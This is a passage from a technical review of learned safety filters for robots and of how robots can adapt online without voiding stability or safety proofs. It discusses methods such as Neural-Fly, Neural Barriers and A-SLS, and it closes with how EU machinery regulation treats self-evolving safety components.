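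The *overlap* measures how poorly a latent distinguishes safe commands from hazardous ones. Similar latents and commands are grouped into cells, and the overlap is the share of recorded safe commands whose cell also contains a hazardous one. If 150 of 1,000 safe commands share a cell with a hazardous command, the overlap is 15 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then refuse at least those 150 safe commands to refuse every recorded hazard.

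They also prove a bound that holds for any encoder and any classifier. The classifier scores held-out hazardous commands by how dangerous they appear. With 99 of these commands and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, the filter refuses any command that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest score among the 99. It then accepts a new hazardous command with probability at most 5 percent. If the backup policy provably keeps the robot recoverable, the probability of leaving the recoverable states in one step is also at most 5 percent.

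This guarantee applies to the physical outcome because the labels record whether the backup succeeded. It covers single steps rather than whole runs, and it holds only if new hazards resemble the calibration hazards. A poor classifier has the same miss rate as a good one but usually rejects more safe commands.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use safety labels in a simulated navigation task. The first trained a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, the second added the labels to the world model's own training, and the third trained a separate encoder for safety. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe commands and let the robot reach the most goals.

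Tabbara and colleagues also found, in a comparison of vision models, that retraining general-purpose encoders for the safety task substantially improved collision avoidance. But retraining changes the latents, so a world model trained on the old ones can no longer be used.

### What lidar filters prove

Lidar measures distances directly, which makes parts of a proof easier. *LOCUS*, a controller by Dawson and colleagues, uses a barrier function that takes a lidar scan as input instead of the robot's position, so the function can still apply when someone moves the obstacles. A Lyapunov function based on the distance and direction to the goal guides the robot there. If an obstacle blocks the way, the robot explores along its edge.

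Dawson and colleagues prove that if both functions are valid, the robot stays safe and, if a safe path exists, eventually reaches the goal. Both functions are neural networks, and the evidence that they are valid is that a check of 100,000 sampled states found no violation. The controller also predicts the next scan by shifting the current one, and this prediction fails when a new surface comes into view. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, the formal guarantees may not hold in practice.

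The proof also assumes that no obstacle has spikes thin enough to fit between two laser beams. The real robot used 32 beams, which are about 0.2 m apart at a distance of 1 m, so a chair leg could go undetected. In 500 simulated environments, LOCUS had no collisions and reached the goal within 10 seconds in 93.2 percent of runs. A conventional planner was safe in all but two runs, so the main measured advantage of LOCUS was speed. It took 18 milliseconds per decision, compared with 102 for the planner.

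Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, prove a narrower property that holds whatever the network has learned. Their filter starts from a map of occupied and free space around the robot. It calculates the distance d to the nearest observed obstacle, which is negative inside an obstacle, and sets

h = d − r,

where a neural network supplies r. The network's last step can only output positive numbers, so h is always below d. No point inside an observed obstacle can therefore count as safe.

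This does not prove that the robot can stay in the set where h is positive. The ground robot in the study drives at 1 m/s and turns at up to 0.5 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 2 m. If the robot is heading straight at a long wall 1 m away, a crash is unavoidable, and r should be more than 1. If the network instead outputs 0.3 for r, h is 0.7 and the filter treats the state as safe. The network learns r from exact Hamilton-Jacobi solutions for thousands of maps, but nothing bounds its error on a new map. The method also assumes that obstacles do not move and that new ones appear far enough away to avoid.

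On the real ground robot, the filter succeeded in all ten runs, while three planners without it succeeded in two, four and seven. A version that learned h directly, without the guarantee about obstacles, also succeeded in all ten. The runs therefore support learning from exact solutions but do not show that the guarantee prevented any collisions. h sometimes fell slightly below zero, but a buffer around the obstacles prevented contact.

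### Fewer failures without a proof

Other learned filters have only experimental support. In *T-CBF*, Gupta and Xiao trained a barrier function for a small four-wheeled vehicle on just over 4,000 terrain maps made from camera data. They labelled a situation unsafe if the vehicle pitched or rolled too far, or barely moved despite a command to drive. They then used the barrier function to constrain the planned route.

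They compared it with two earlier planners, TAL and WM-VCT, which had no explicit safety constraint. On real rocks, success meant that the vehicle neither tipped over nor got stuck. In simulation, it meant reaching the goal.

| Test | T-CBF | TAL | WM-VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rocks, easy | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Real rocks, medium | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Real rocks, hard | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
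| Simulation | 60.7% | 58.2% | 40.1% |

Over all 30 real runs, T-CBF had four fewer failures than TAL, a difference that could be due to chance. In simulation, it was barely ahead, which Gupta and Xiao attribute to slipping tyres and to distribution shift, because the barrier function was trained only on data from real terrain. They describe their validation as useful evidence but not a formal proof.

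Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, asked whether one filter can protect robots with different bodies. The same gripper movement may be safe for one arm but drive another arm's elbow into an obstacle, so their latent representation describes each link of the robot separately, including its position relative to the scene. They trained the filter on four two-armed robots and tested it in simulation on a fifth, repeating this with each robot left out in turn. The filter reduced collisions on the left-out robot, and training on four robots worked better than training on one.

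*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hardware test. Over 13.3 hours, a robot hand with 16 joints had to move a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck into 4,800 randomly chosen positions. The formula for danger is simple, since an object counts as dropped when it is more than 0.3 m from the hand, but the dynamics of so many contacts are difficult. The filter adds a learned correction to each command, and a single weight sets its strength.

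When a motion-capture system supplied the object's position, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. With only a camera on the wrist, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46. Accurate perception prevented more drops in this task than the filter did, since the hand with the camera and the filter still dropped objects almost three times as often as the hand with motion capture and no filter.

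## How can a robot keep learning in operation without voiding its guarantee?

A model that was accurate in the laboratory can become inaccurate in use as winds rise, batteries weaken and joints wear. *Online adaptation*, changing a model or policy from new data while the robot operates, lets the robot adjust to such changes. But it may also replace the function that the engineers analysed in their proof.

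Some updates, such as retraining a policy behind a fixed safety filter, don't affect the proof. The proof may no longer hold if learning changes something it depends on, such as the dynamics model inside the filter, the model's error bound, or the weights of a controller that has its own stability proof.

### How an update can undo a proof

Suppose an engineer has shown that the braking drone's model of the air is never wrong by more than 0.5 m/s². The drone then meets gusts at a height of 2 m and retrains the model, a neural network, on them. Retraining can change the network's predictions at every height, so the new network may be better at 2 m but wrong by 1.5 m/s² at 0.5 m, where the drone has no new data. The bound was proved only for the old network, and verifying a new one takes far longer than the 0.02 seconds between commands, since even the fastest planar quadrotor proof took 49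 seconds.

Even if every version of a controller is stable, switching between versions may not be. Suppose a robot has two errors, a and b, and two controllers that change them at each step as follows:

- Controller 1: the new a is 2b, and the new b is 0.
- Controller 2: the new a is 0, and the new b is 2a.

Either controller alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. But if the robot starts at a = 0 and b = 1 and alternates between them, beginning with controller 1, the errors become (2, 0), (0, 4), then (8, 0), and the nonzero error keeps doubling at every step. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, which can rise while the other controller is running. A proof for a changing controller therefore needs either a single function that keeps falling through every change or a rule that limits when the controller can change.

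An update also changes the data the robot collects. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) analyses a network that learns from recordings made under one controller and then helps to control the robot. Once it does, the robot visits different states, so the best weights change too. Lippi proposes to keep learning online, but slowly enough for the robot's motion to settle between significant changes in the weights. The size of each learning step must also stay below 2/L, where L is the greatest rate at which the slope of the training error can change. Lippi acknowledges that L is too hard to compute during operation, and capped the size of each step instead. In a simulation of a single exoskeleton joint, removing this cap made the network overreact and the joint chatter.

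### A frozen network with twelve adjustable weights

One way to keep a proof valid is to let very little change. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built a drone controller that adapts only 12 numbers in flight. They write the residual force as

f(x, w) ≈ φ(x) a(w),

where x contains the drone's velocity, attitude and rotor commands, and w stands for the wind. The network φ turns the 11 numbers in x into four features. The weights a combine these features into a force, with four weights for each of the three directions. The network's own weights, about 6,900 of them, stay frozen during flight.

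O'Connell and colleagues prove that a product of this form can approximate any analytic function of x and w if the network is large enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether four features are enough for real wind.

The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, with the drone following random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s. The team used *meta-learning*, which trains a model on several conditions so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In each round, the program picks one wind and draws two separate batches of the data recorded in it. It calculates the weights *a* that best fit the first batch, then adjusts φ so that the same weights predict the second batch better. Over many rounds, φ becomes a set of features that a few weights can adapt to any of the six winds.

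A drone tilts into the wind, so the network φ could learn to recognise each wind from the tilt and memorise the matching force, which would be useless in a new wind. To prevent this, a second network is trained to predict the wind from the features, and training rewards φ when that prediction is wrong. O'Connell and colleagues also used spectral normalization because the rotor commands are among φ's inputs, as they are in Neural Lander.

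During flight, the controller measures the residual force y and updates its estimate â of the weights according to

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs.

The first term slowly pulls the weights toward zero. The second corrects them when the predicted force φâ differs from the measured one. The third corrects them when the drone strays from its path, as measured by s, the combined position and velocity error used in Neural Lander's proof. R reflects how noisy the force measurements are. P sets the speed of learning, and the controller raises P for weights whose estimates are uncertain.

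With a single weight, let φ = 2, â = 0.5, y = 1.6 N, λ = 0.1, P = 0.1, R = 0.2 and s = 0.3 m/s. The controller predicts a force of 1 N, which is 0.6 N too low. The three terms are −0.05, 0.6 and 0.06, so the weight rises at 0.61 per second.

### One proof for the robot and its weights

A simplified calculation shows why the tracking term matters. Suppose there is one weight, the wind and P are constant, the measurements are exact, and λ is zero. Let ã = â − a be the error in the weight, and suppose the feature can represent the force perfectly. The drone's motion then follows

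m ds/dt = −Ks − φã,

where K is the strength of the ordinary feedback. Take the Lyapunov function

V = ½ms² + ã²/(2P),

which counts the error in the weight as well as the error in the motion. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −Ks² − φ²ã²/R ≤ 0.

The drone's motion contributes −φãs to this rate, and the tracking term in the adaptation law contributes +φãs, so the two cancel. Without the tracking term, a wrong weight could make V rise. The cancellation ensures that V never rises, even if the weight changes at every moment. The engineer does not need a new certificate after each update, because V covers both the drone and its learning.

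A hovering drone produces nearly constant features, so its data determine only one combination of the four weights in each direction. Many older adaptation laws guarantee exponential convergence only under *persistent excitation*, meaning that the robot moves in enough different ways to determine every weight. O'Connell and colleagues do not need this condition, because the first term pulls the weights toward zero and so stops the unobserved ones from drifting. However, it also pulls correct weights slightly away from their true values.

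Their full theorem allows for changing wind, noise and imperfect features. If the desired path has bounded derivatives, the position error shrinks exponentially to a ball whose radius is at most the largest value over time of

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖).

Here d is the part of the force that no choice of weights can represent, ε is the measurement noise, and da/dt describes how fast the wind changes. The three constants depend on the network and the controller's settings.

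The unknown d plays the same role as the learning error in Neural Lander. Twelve minutes of data cannot prove a limit on d, especially for winds above 6.1 m/s, which the training data did not include.

### Flights in winds up to 12.1 m/s

O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6 kg drone in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel, for six laps in each condition. They compared Neural-Fly with a conventional nonlinear controller, which corrects for accumulated past errors, and with L1 adaptive control and incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which both estimate the residual force directly from recent measurements. They also tested Neural-Fly's adaptation law with constants in place of the network's features. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres.

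| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly's law, no network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

On average, Neural-Fly's error was 66 percent lower than the conventional controller's, 42 percent lower than with L1 and 35 percent lower than with INDI. Comparing Neural-Fly with the version without a network shows most clearly what the learned features add, because nothing else differs. The features reduced the error by 35 to 42 percent in the two steady conditions within the training range, and by 22 to 23 percent in the two stronger steady winds. In the varying wind, they reduced it by 43 percent, although the drone had trained only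 in steady winds.

The features also transferred between drones. A network trained on flights of a 1.4 kg drone gave errors only 0.5 to 1.1 cm larger on the 2.6 kg drone. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and a light breeze, Neural-Fly's mean error was 7.5 cm.

In a wind of 3.1 m/s, the 85 cm wide drone flew through gates 110 cm wide, which leaves 12.5 cm on each side when the drone is centred. Neural-Fly's average errors were well below this, but a collision depends on the largest error. Showing that the error ball fits inside the gate would require a numerical limit on d.

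### Adapting every layer

If the wind produces an effect that the frozen features cannot express, changing the last 12 weights will not help. Adapting every layer would make the model more expressive, but O'Connell and colleagues warn that doing so is usually too slow for a control loop and can produce unpredictable outputs.

Adapting the inner layers also complicates the proof. In Neural-Fly, the error in the predicted force is exactly φ times the error in the weights, apart from d. The inner layers affect the output nonlinearly, so for them this relation is only approximate, with a remainder that grows with the square of the weight error. Researchers have still proved for several adaptation laws that the weight error stays bounded when the network learns from its current prediction error.

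*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) extends such proofs to networks that learn from whole stretches of motion. The program predicts how the robot should have moved over a short window, compares this with the recording, and adjusts all the weights. Patil shows that the correction is the sum of two parts. The first is the weight error multiplied by a positive semidefinite matrix, which never pushes the weights in the wrong direction, and the second is a remainder with an explicit bound. Patil then uses a quadratic Lyapunov function to prove that the weight error stays bounded if the window is short and the program's settings satisfy certain inequalities. The program also pulls the weights toward zero and confines them to a fixed ball.

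Patil assumes that another controller already keeps the robot's state bounded, so the theorem guarantees the learning but not the robot's stability. Unless the motion is varied enough, the guaranteed limit on the weight error is also no tighter than the ball that already confines the weights. The method had the lowest median prediction error in three of four simulated tasks with noisy velocity readings. Noise increased the error of a competing method, which estimates accelerations, up to eightfold.

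### Admitting only updates that pass a test

A robot can also replace its whole controller if it first checks that the change preserves stability. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) derives such a check for controllers similar to the Youla parameterisation, in which a network responds to the calculated disturbance. The network's *gain* is the largest possible ratio of the total size of its output to the total size of its input. Any single network with a finite gain keeps the robot stable, but repeatedly replacing the network can still cause instability.

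Let G be the gain of the stabilised robot, g the gain of the proposed network, and |x| the distance of the present state from the target. The robot may adopt the new network at its ith update only if

G(g + 1)|x| ≤ rᵢ,

where rᵢ is a budget that the designer chose in advance. The gain g must also stay below a fixed cap.

Suppose G = 2 and the current budget is 0.6. The new network may have a gain of up to 2 at a distance of 0.1 from the target, but only up to 0.5 at a distance of 0.2. At 0.3 or more, the robot must keep its old network. The robot can therefore switch to an aggressive controller only when it is close to its target.

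The proof follows the robot from one update to the next. At each update, the new network starts with an empty memory and treats the present state as if it were a disturbance. The total size of the motion until the next update is then at most

rᵢ + C‖wᵢ‖,

where wᵢ is the actual disturbance in that interval and C is a constant. If the budgets and the disturbances each have a finite total over all time, the motion does too, however many updates there are. In the earlier example with two errors, a test of this kind would refuse further switches once the errors had grown too large, and the controller then in charge would bring them to zero.

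The budgets limit how long the robot can keep learning freely. If they halve after each update, the fifth budget is 0.0375, and a network with a gain of 2 can take over only within 0.00625 of the target. If disturbances never fade, the designer can keep the budgets constant, but the theorem then guarantees only that the state remains bounded.

Saccani and colleagues offer two ways to apply the test. The robot can attempt an update on a fixed schedule and calculate the largest gain allowed at that moment, or it can keep the gain fixed and update only when its state is close enough to the target. In both cases training can stop early, because stability depends on the gain and not on how good the new network is.

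In a simulation of two vehicles passing through a narrow gap, online updates reduced the average cost by 35.1 percent compared with a fixed network trained in advance. With sudden disturbances that were absent from the fixed network's training, the reduction was 40.3 percent. Online updates also lowered the cost when a vehicle had to follow a circle among moving obstacles.

The theorem does not guarantee that the vehicles avoid those obstacles. Collisions only add to the cost the network is trained to minimise. The method calculates the disturbance from a model of the robot, and Saccani and colleagues leave robustness to errors in that model for future work.

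### Letting learning change the safety margin

For obstacles, the robot needs a filter, and learning can make the filter less cautious. Take the robot at a distance x from a wall, whose velocity is u + d. If a learned model predicts the disturbance as d̂, with an error of at most D, the barrier filter must require

u ≥ D − d̂ − 2x.

Suppose the wind pushes the robot toward the wall at 0.4 m/s. At x = 0.5 m, an accurate model with d̂ = −0.4 and D = 0.1 allows commands down to −0.5 m/s. If the wind then stops, the old model is wrong by 0.4. If the filter detects this and raises D to 0.4, it allows commands only down to −0.2 m/s. Once the model has learned that d̂ = 0 and D has returned to 0.1, the limit is −0.9 m/s. An outdated model therefore slows the robot without making it unsafe, provided that D rises quickly enough to cover the model's error.

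Earlier *adaptive barrier functions* preserve the safety proof during learning by assuming that the disturbance has the simple form d = Y(x)ϑ, where the designer supplies the functions Y and the filter learns the constants ϑ. The proof fails if Y cannot express the real disturbance. For example, if Y is constant, no value of ϑ fits a wind that blows only in one corner of the room.

*Neural Barriers* uses a neural network for d̂ instead. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, run three processes at different speeds:

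- The filter corrects commands 100 times a second, using the latest available model and error bound.
- Weighted conformal prediction updates the error bound 10 times a second.
- A program retrains the residual network on recent data, and a new version is ready about twice a second.

Separating the processes lets the network learn from a long stretch of data without slowing the filter. When a new network takes over, the program discards the old calibration errors and collects new ones, so the bound applies to the network in use. Successive errors in a flight are not exchangeable, so the method gives recent errors more weight. This reduces the effect of changing conditions, but the stated coverage still holds only if the next error resembles the recent ones.

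The bound lags behind sudden changes. The drone in the experiments kept up to 120 calibration errors from the last second and used a 90 percent bound. If all errors had equal weight, a sudden gust would have to affect about 12 of them before the bound reflected it, which would take 0.1 seconds.

As with SI-OCP, the program cannot measure the model's error directly. Pan and colleagues prove a bound that uses the error in the predicted state instead. If the predicted state is wrong by at most q, then the model's error is at most

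(Lₜlₜ + Lₕlₕ)/2 + (Lₕ + 2)q.

Lₜ and Lₕ are the Lipschitz constants of the true residual and the network, and lₜ and lₕ limit how fast the true and predicted states can change. With Lₜ = Lₕ = 0.4, lₜ = lₕ = 1 and q = 0.05, the bound is 0.52. Even perfect predictions would reduce it only to 0.4, because the first term does not depend on the prediction error.

This proved bound can cancel the benefit of learning. In a simulation with a changing disturbance and one obstacle, a robust filter that did not learn a model kept the robot 1.59 m from the obstacle on average. With the proved bound, Neural Barriers kept it farther away, at 2.62 m. With an approximate bound, which estimates the residual from the difference between successive measured states, the distance fell to 0.36 m. No violations occurred in any of these cases.

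Pan and colleagues used the approximate bound on the real drone, a 38 g quadrotor. It flew a figure of eight around two obstacles while three fans blew air at 7.6 m/s. The filter had to keep it at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. The table gives averages over five 150-second flights with each filter.

| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance from the obstacle surface |
|---|---|---|
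| Robust, without a learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive barrier function, constant Y | 53.01% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, first training after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, first training after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, trained beforehand on 150 s | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural Barriers, trained beforehand on 300 s | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

Neural Barriers was far safer than the adaptive barrier function and let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust filter did, but the robust filter had the fewest violations. More training beforehand also made the drone fly closer to the obstacles and spend more time too close to them.

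The theorem does not cover the approximate bound, so the violations do not contradict it. Even a valid 90 percent bound could fail for 1,500 of the 15,000 commands in a flight. In the simulations, Pan and colleagues set the target at only 60 percent, because a higher target made the robot too cautious at the start. Coverage alone can't explain why the robot avoided collisions in those simulations.

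### When the margin leaves no safe command

A wide margin can also leave the filter with no command it can allow. For example, the robot at the wall had to retreat at 0.3 m/s, but its motors could reach only 0.2 m/s. Reducing D from 0.3 to 0.2 m/s would solve the problem.

In *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) propose that whenever no command passes the safety check, the robot should explore and update a Gaussian process until one does. Because the robot has a maximum speed, it has some time to learn before it reaches the boundary. At 1 m/s, a robot 0.1 m from the wall needs at least 0.1 seconds to reach it, and in that time a sensor with 1,000 readings a second can supply 100 measurements. Capone and colleagues prove that, if measurements come fast enough, then with high probability the uncertainty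 shrinks enough for a command to pass before the robot reaches the boundary.

The method needs neither a dynamics model nor a backup controller, but it needs other prior knowledge: a valid barrier function, a speed limit, a bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown dynamics, and assurance that a command that is safe by some margin always exists. It may also require a higher sampling rate than a real robot can achieve. The tests were simulations of a car's cruise control and a quadcopter.

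### Shrinking a set of possible parameters

If the designer knows the form of the equations, the robot can keep a set of possible parameter values instead of an error bound around a network. *Robust adaptive predictive control* plans motions that are safe for every value in the set and uses new measurements to narrow it.

Suppose a steady wind pushes a drone sideways by an unknown amount between −1 and 1 m/s², and a measurement gives the push to within 0.3 m/s². The controller can then cancel the measured part. In the following second, the wind can move the drone off its path by at most ½ × 0.3 × 1² = 0.15 m, compared with 0.5 m if the controller had learned nothing. The controller can compute this 0.15 m limit before the measurement, because it does not depend on the reading.

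Many earlier methods plan with the current set and benefit from learning only after it has happened. In *Planning to Learn*, Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026) include guaranteed future learning in the plan. Their method, A-SLS, calculates how much the set is guaranteed to shrink along each candidate path, even with the worst permitted measurements. It can therefore use narrower safety margins later in the plan, or choose a path that reveals more. In one simulation, a drone with an added incentive to learn flew higher, where disturbances were weaker, and measured the wind more accurately.

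The set of possible parameters in A-SLS always contains the true ones if they stay constant and the disturbances never exceed their assumed limits. The uncertainty in each parameter never grows, which is a disadvantage if the parameter changes, because the set may then exclude the new value. The error bound in Neural Barriers can widen again after such a change. A-SLS also can't learn an effect that is missing from its equations, whereas a neural network might.

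Srinivasan and colleagues tested A-SLS on a small drone whose acceleration at full thrust was uncertain. The controller started with an estimate of 13.5 m/s², within a range from 11.5 to 15.5, while the true value was 12.26. Based on that estimate, the drone should have hovered at about 73 percent thrust, but it needed 80 percent and sank at first. After about half a second, the estimate had improved enough for the drone to recover, and it reached its goal in all 15 flights. The guaranteed range shrank from 2 to about 1.1 m/s² on either side of the estimate, although the estimate was off by only 0.3 on average. Each plan took about 8 milliseconds to compute, well within the 50 available.

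A simulated four-legged robot had to learn the damping of eight joints while walking past an obstacle. It succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, compared with 24 of 40 without adaptation. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made the errors in the robot's model larger than the guarantee assumes, so these runs show how well the method works outside its guarantee.

### What an update means for certification

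A manufacturer must also satisfy a regulator that the machine will remain safe after it has learned. In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as factory arms and warehouse robots but excludes means of transport by air, so drones fall mainly under aviation law.

Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists exceptions that require an independent *notified body* to take part. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

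It therefore matters which part of the system learns. If a robot arm's learned policy sits behind a fixed filter, the filter ensures the safety function, and retraining the policy arguably does not make the filter self-evolving. In a design like Neural Barriers, the model and the margin inside the filter change during operation, so the filter would probably belong on the list. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a safety network that was trained before sale and has not changed since.

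Annex III requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. These requirements suit designs that let the manufacturer analyse a whole family of updates in advance, such as an adaptation law with one proof covering all its weights, a test that every new controller must pass, or a fixed set of possible parameters. Unrestricted retraining is much harder to justify, because nobody can assess the resulting networks before they exist.

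An update that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, even one that changes only software, can count as a *substantial modification* if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A company that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including a new conformity assessment. If a notified body has examined and approved a type of machine, the manufacturer must report changes that may affect its conformity and obtain additional approval for them.

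Self-evolving safety systems must also record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to keep this data for a year. A robot that switches to a new network twice a second would use up to 57,600 networks in an eight-hour shift. An investigator reconstructing a decision would need to know which network was running at the time.
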